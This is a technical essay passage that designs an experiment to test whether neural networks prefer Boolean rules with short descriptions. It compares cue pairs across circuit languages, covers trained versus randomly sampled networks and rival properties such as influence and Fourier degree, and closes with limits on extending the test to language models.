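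Complete tables also exist for other languages. Cox and Alex Healy found the smallest formula for every five-input rule using only AND and OR, not counting negations and without reusing intermediate results (Cox, 2011, *Minimal Boolean Formulas*). The longest needs 28 operators. Allowing XOR reduced the maximum to 12. Haaswijk and colleagues found the smallest circuits for the same rules using three-input gates, and no rule needs more than five gates. An experimenter can therefore look up each pair of cues in four languages before training.

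### Choosing the cues

Consider two rules that share only the third input:

- The selector rule copies the first input if the third is 1, and the second input if the third is 0.
- The majority rule outputs 1 if at least two of the last three inputs are 1.

They agree on 16 of the 32 inputs. Each outputs 1 on 16 inputs, including 8 of the 16 on which they disagree, so label balance favours neither. The next table compares them with three other rules and adds another language, made of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that circuits of these gates can be interpreted as a discrete analogue of neural networks. The last column gives total influence, the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone.

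| Rule | Two-input gates | AND/OR operators | Three-input gates | Threshold gates | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selector | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Majority of three | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| An odd number of three are 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Majority of all five | more than 4 | more than 4 | more than 2 | 1 | 1.9 |

With two-input gates, the selector is 3.3 bits shorter than majority, which gives odds of about 10 to 1 in its favour. Listing Cox's AND/OR formulas in the same way gives a gap of 2.5 bits and odds of about 6 to 1. With three-input gates the rules tie, and with threshold gates majority is shorter. This pair therefore fails the requirement that one rule be shorter in several reasonable languages, unless there is a good reason to exclude threshold gates.

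Pairs that meet this requirement are easy to find. For example, copying an input has a shorter description than the selector in every column. But copying also depends on fewer inputs and has less influence. Among the simplest rules, pairs whose difference in description length holds across languages tend to differ in other ways that could explain the result.

Rules other than the two cues can also fit the training data. For the selector and majority pair, no rule with two gates or fewer fits all 16 labels, but at least two other rules with three gates do. One of them is "the first and third inputs are both 1, or the last two are". The majority of all five inputs also fits every training label. This rule is long in the usual gate languages, but a single unit with equal weights can compute it, so a network might well learn it instead of either cue. On the inputs where the cues disagree, it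 matches majority of three 10 times and the selector 6 times. An experimenter could avoid rules like this by rejecting cue pairs whose training labels a single threshold unit can fit.

Long cues are mostly unusable because of this competition. On average, about 1.9 rules with four gates or fewer (122,648 / 65,536) fit a given labelling of 16 inputs, and 17 rules with five gates or fewer do. Many shorter rules would therefore usually fit a six-gate cue's training labels as well as the cue does. The best cues have at most four gates, which leaves 122 groups. These contain about 7.5 billion pairs of rules, or at least a million after allowing for symmetry, although many of the pairs won't agree on exactly half of the inputs or have balanced labels.

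### Running the test

Suppose an experimenter selects 1,000 pairs with a range of gaps and records their lengths in every language. For each pair, the experimenter then trains 1,000 networks from different random weights on the 16 inputs on which the pair agrees. Coding the inputs as −1 and 1 and giving each unit a threshold term would help, because inverting an input would then only reverse the signs of its weights. Equivalent rules would therefore be equally likely under random weights, just as they have equal gate counts.

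For each pair, one would plot

log₂ (networks following cue 1 / networks following cue 2)

against L₂ − L₁, the difference in length in bits. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−L(f)) and training samples from that prior, the slope is 1. In Knuth's language, this means that the odds rise roughly tenfold for each extra gate. A less efficient code would predict a different slope per gate. For example, there are 100 possible first gates, from ten pairs of inputs and ten operations that use both, so spelling out a circuit gate by gate takes 6.6 bits for the first gate and more for later ones. The experimenter therefore has to fix the conversion to bits as well as the language.

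With 1,000 runs per pair, we can measure odds of up to a few hundred to 1. If every run follows the same cue, we can conclude only that the odds are probably above about 300 to 1. Gaps of up to two gates are therefore the most informative, and the analysis should use the counts directly instead of discarding pairs in which one cue was never followed.

The number of pairs matters more than the number of seeds. Extra seeds make the odds for one pair more precise, but they don't show whether another pair with the same gap would give the same odds. Suppose the pairs scatter around the line by 9 bits, the difference between the two RNA shapes' shortfalls, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 5 bits. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.06. In practice it would be larger, because some pairs share rules and many would have odds too extreme to measure.

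The test needs little computing. A network with two hidden layers of 40 units has about 1,900 weights. One run takes about 10^9 arithmetic operations, assuming six per weight for each example and 5,000 passes over the 16 inputs. A million runs therefore take about 10^15 operations. A graphics card capable of 10^13 operations per second would finish them in about three hours even at 1% of its capacity.

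Networks that mix the cues are also less of a problem here than with images, because running a network on all 32 inputs identifies its function exactly. The main count could include networks that match a cue on at least 12 of the 16 inputs where the cues disagree, with separate counts for exact matches and for networks that follow neither cue. The threshold should be fixed in advance, because moving it can change the odds.

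The prediction can also allow for mixtures. The cp4space database finds the smallest circuit for a five-input rule in about 209 nanoseconds, so looking up all 65,536 functions that fit the labels takes about 14 milliseconds. Adding 2^(−L) over the functions that count as following each cue gives predicted odds for the whole group, including near-copies. If the theory is right, the same sum over functions that follow neither cue should predict how often those appear.

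### Comparing trained and random networks

A slope among trained networks could come from the prior or from SGD. To separate them, an experimenter can draw random weights, keep the networks that fit the 16 labels, and count how many follow each cue. Peleg and Hein (2024) used this guess-and-check method on small sets of images in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*.

Their results suggest the comparison is worth making. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly drawn networks averaged 82.8% correct on new images. Networks trained by SGD got 83.6% when their initial weights were uniform between −1 and 1, but 96.3% with a standard initialisation. An earlier study had used the −1 to 1 range and concluded that SGD adds little. Peleg and Hein argue that its training had effectively stopped too early, because large initial weights make the loss small as soon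 as the labels fit. They also found that extra width helped SGD-trained networks but hardly changed random ones, while extra depth hurt both. A cue experiment should therefore use standard initial weights and more than one width.

Finding one network that fits the labels takes 1/P(S) random draws on average, where P(S) is the total probability of the functions that fit. The probabilities of all 65,536 ways to label 16 inputs add up to 1, so P(S) averages 1/65,536. For a labelling of average probability, 10^10 draws, the number that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, would give about 150,000 fitting networks. One could reuse the same draws for every pair, because each random network's function is a 32-bit truth table that can be checked against any labels. The computation would again take about 10^15 operations.

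It is less certain whether both cues would turn up often enough. If the rank law that Valle Pérez and colleagues found for seven inputs also held for five, and shorter circuits always ranked higher, the least common three-gate rule would appear about 35,000 times in 10^10 draws and the least common four-gate rule about 3,700 times. But "the last two inputs are equal" takes only one gate, and Mingard and colleagues never saw it in 10^8 draws, so probability can't follow Knuth's gate count closely, at least for their network.

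With six inputs and 32 agreement inputs, an average labelling would need 2^32 draws to find one fitting network, so 10^10 draws would find about two. With seven inputs, it would need 2^64. Simple labellings are more probable and so need fewer draws, but a large random comparison stops being practical at about six inputs. Peleg and Hein likewise restricted their study to two classes and few examples because the computation required grows exponentially.

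Pakman and colleagues' method could extend the comparison. It takes a random walk through the settings of a network with binary weights and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk accepts a step from a combination with estimated count g to one with count g′ with probability min(1, g/g′), which pushes it towards rare combinations that ordinary sampling would miss. Pakman and colleagues applied it with up to 600 training images. The method would measure cue preference if test accuracy were replaced with the number of disagreement inputs on which the network's output matches cue 1, although only for binary weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* offers another substitute, but its method estimates the volume around one trained network, and a rule may occupy many separate regions.

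### What else short rules have in common

Even if the slope is positive, several explanations other than description length would remain possible, because a rule with few gates usually has other properties that may make networks more likely to learn it.

A circuit with g two-input gates can depend on at most g + 1 inputs, so very short rules ignore most of the input. They also tend to have low influence, and influence and length cannot be separated in the plots by Valle Pérez and colleagues. Label balance is related to length too. Mingard and colleagues proved that a rule on n inputs with t ones in its truth table has a formula with fewer than 2n × min(t, 2^n − t) operators, so a five-input rule with two ones needs fewer than 20.

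Fourier degree is another rival to description length. Any Boolean rule can be written as a sum of products of inputs coded as −1 and 1, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. Copying has degree 1, the selector has degree 2, and majority of three has degree 3. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that certain networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn low-degree terms first, which would favour the selector over majority regardless of their gate counts.

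The selector and majority rules show how closely two short rules can be matched. They have the same label balance, number of relevant inputs and total influence, but they differ in degree. The selector is shorter and also has the lower degree, so if a network preferred it, either property could explain the preference.

Long rules offer much more room for matching. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) calculated degree and total influence for all five-input functions. Influence can take at most 81 values, degree 6, and label balance 17 if a rule and its inverse are treated alike. That makes at most 8,262 combinations for 616,126 groups, or an average of at least about 75 groups per combination. Many groups must therefore match on all three properties, and some of these probably differ in gate count. But most of those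 rules have more than six gates, and at that length a shorter rule would usually fit the training data too. Among the 122 groups that make good cues, exact matches on every property may be scarce. Nobody seems to have counted them, though the existing tables would make this easy.

If there are too few matches, a good alternative is to use pairs in which length predicts one cue and the competing properties predict the other. The rule "an odd number of the last three inputs are 1" takes two gates, one fewer than the selector, but has twice the influence and a higher degree. The two rules agree on exactly half of the inputs, and no single threshold unit can fit the labels they share. If networks followed the odd-number rule, length in Knuth's language would have predicted their choice correctly, while influence and degree would not. If they followed the selector, influence, degree and the length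 of an AND/OR formula would all remain possible explanations. A statistical model fitted to many such pairs could estimate the effect of each property, as long as the properties aren't too closely correlated.

Learning speed, measured by training networks on each rule alone and counting the steps, needs different treatment. It would be better to report the slope both with and without adjusting for speed than to match pairs on it. If networks choose short rules because they learn them faster, then speed is part of how length affects the choice, and matching on it would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure. A slope that disappears only after the adjustment would suggest that length affects the choice through learning speed, but it wouldn't show that length is irrelevant.

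### How to read the possible results

A positive slope in every language, with influence, degree and balance matched, would be good evidence that networks favour short rules and that this preference doesn't depend on one choice of gates. A slope near 1 would support something like a 2^(−K) prior, whereas a slope of 0.2 would mean that a 10-bit gap gives odds of only 4 to 1. If randomly drawn networks had the same slope as trained ones, it would probably come from the parameter-function map. If only trained networks had it, the experiment would support a simplicity bias in SGD and count against the usual explanation from random sampling.

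A positive slope in only one language would be harder to interpret. If that language were threshold gates, the natural explanation would be that networks consist of similar units and easily compute what those units compute. This could still be a useful theory, because one could calculate the lengths without training a network. But anyone who tries five languages has five chances to find a slope, so the successful language should have to predict the results for new pairs. Success in one language would also give little reason to expect description lengths in English or Python to put the cues in the same order.

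The slope might also disappear once the other properties are matched. Length would then have been a proxy for another property, such as low influence. It could still predict choices fairly well in unmatched pairs, because short rules usually have low influence. This result wouldn't refute the simplicity bound, which allows a short rule to be rare, but it would weaken the case for using the bound to predict which cue wins.

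If most networks followed neither cue, the slope would describe only an unusual minority of them, and the full list of 65,536 functions would be more informative. One could check whether the functions that networks learned had short descriptions in any of the languages, or whether they resembled the majority function of all five inputs, which has a long description in most gate languages but is easy for a single unit to compute.

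### Beyond small Boolean tasks

Exact description lengths are known for every rule only up to five inputs. With six inputs, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 rules, which fall into 200 trillion groups. One could still look for the smallest circuits for a few chosen rules, but Haaswijk and colleagues note that no efficient general method is known and that researchers conjecture the problem is intractable. Comparing a learned circuit with the minimum also requires that both use the same kinds of gates. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) used a special training method to produce a multiplier circuit with nine nodes, one more than the exact minimum for a matching set of gates, but warns that the comparison depends on the representation.

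No table lists exact description lengths for photographs and text. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says that complexity measures designed for trained networks depend on how the network is parameterised, and that alternatives inspired by Kolmogorov complexity are typically specific to one problem. The remaining options are hand-written descriptions, such as grammars, and prequential codes. Donoway and colleagues point out that prequential codes depend on the learning algorithm, so using them risks circularity.

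Language models are also harder to test because they are trained on text before they face the choice between cues. Even a slope of exactly 1 in small networks with random initial weights would not establish the prior of a model that already has concepts such as colour, honesty or reward. For goals, there is no agreed list of situations in which to compare two candidates, so we can't write out a truth table or be sure that the goals agree throughout training. An argument that one goal takes 50 fewer bits to describe than another therefore depends on someone's choice of concepts and code, and a five-input experiment can't show that the choice is right.
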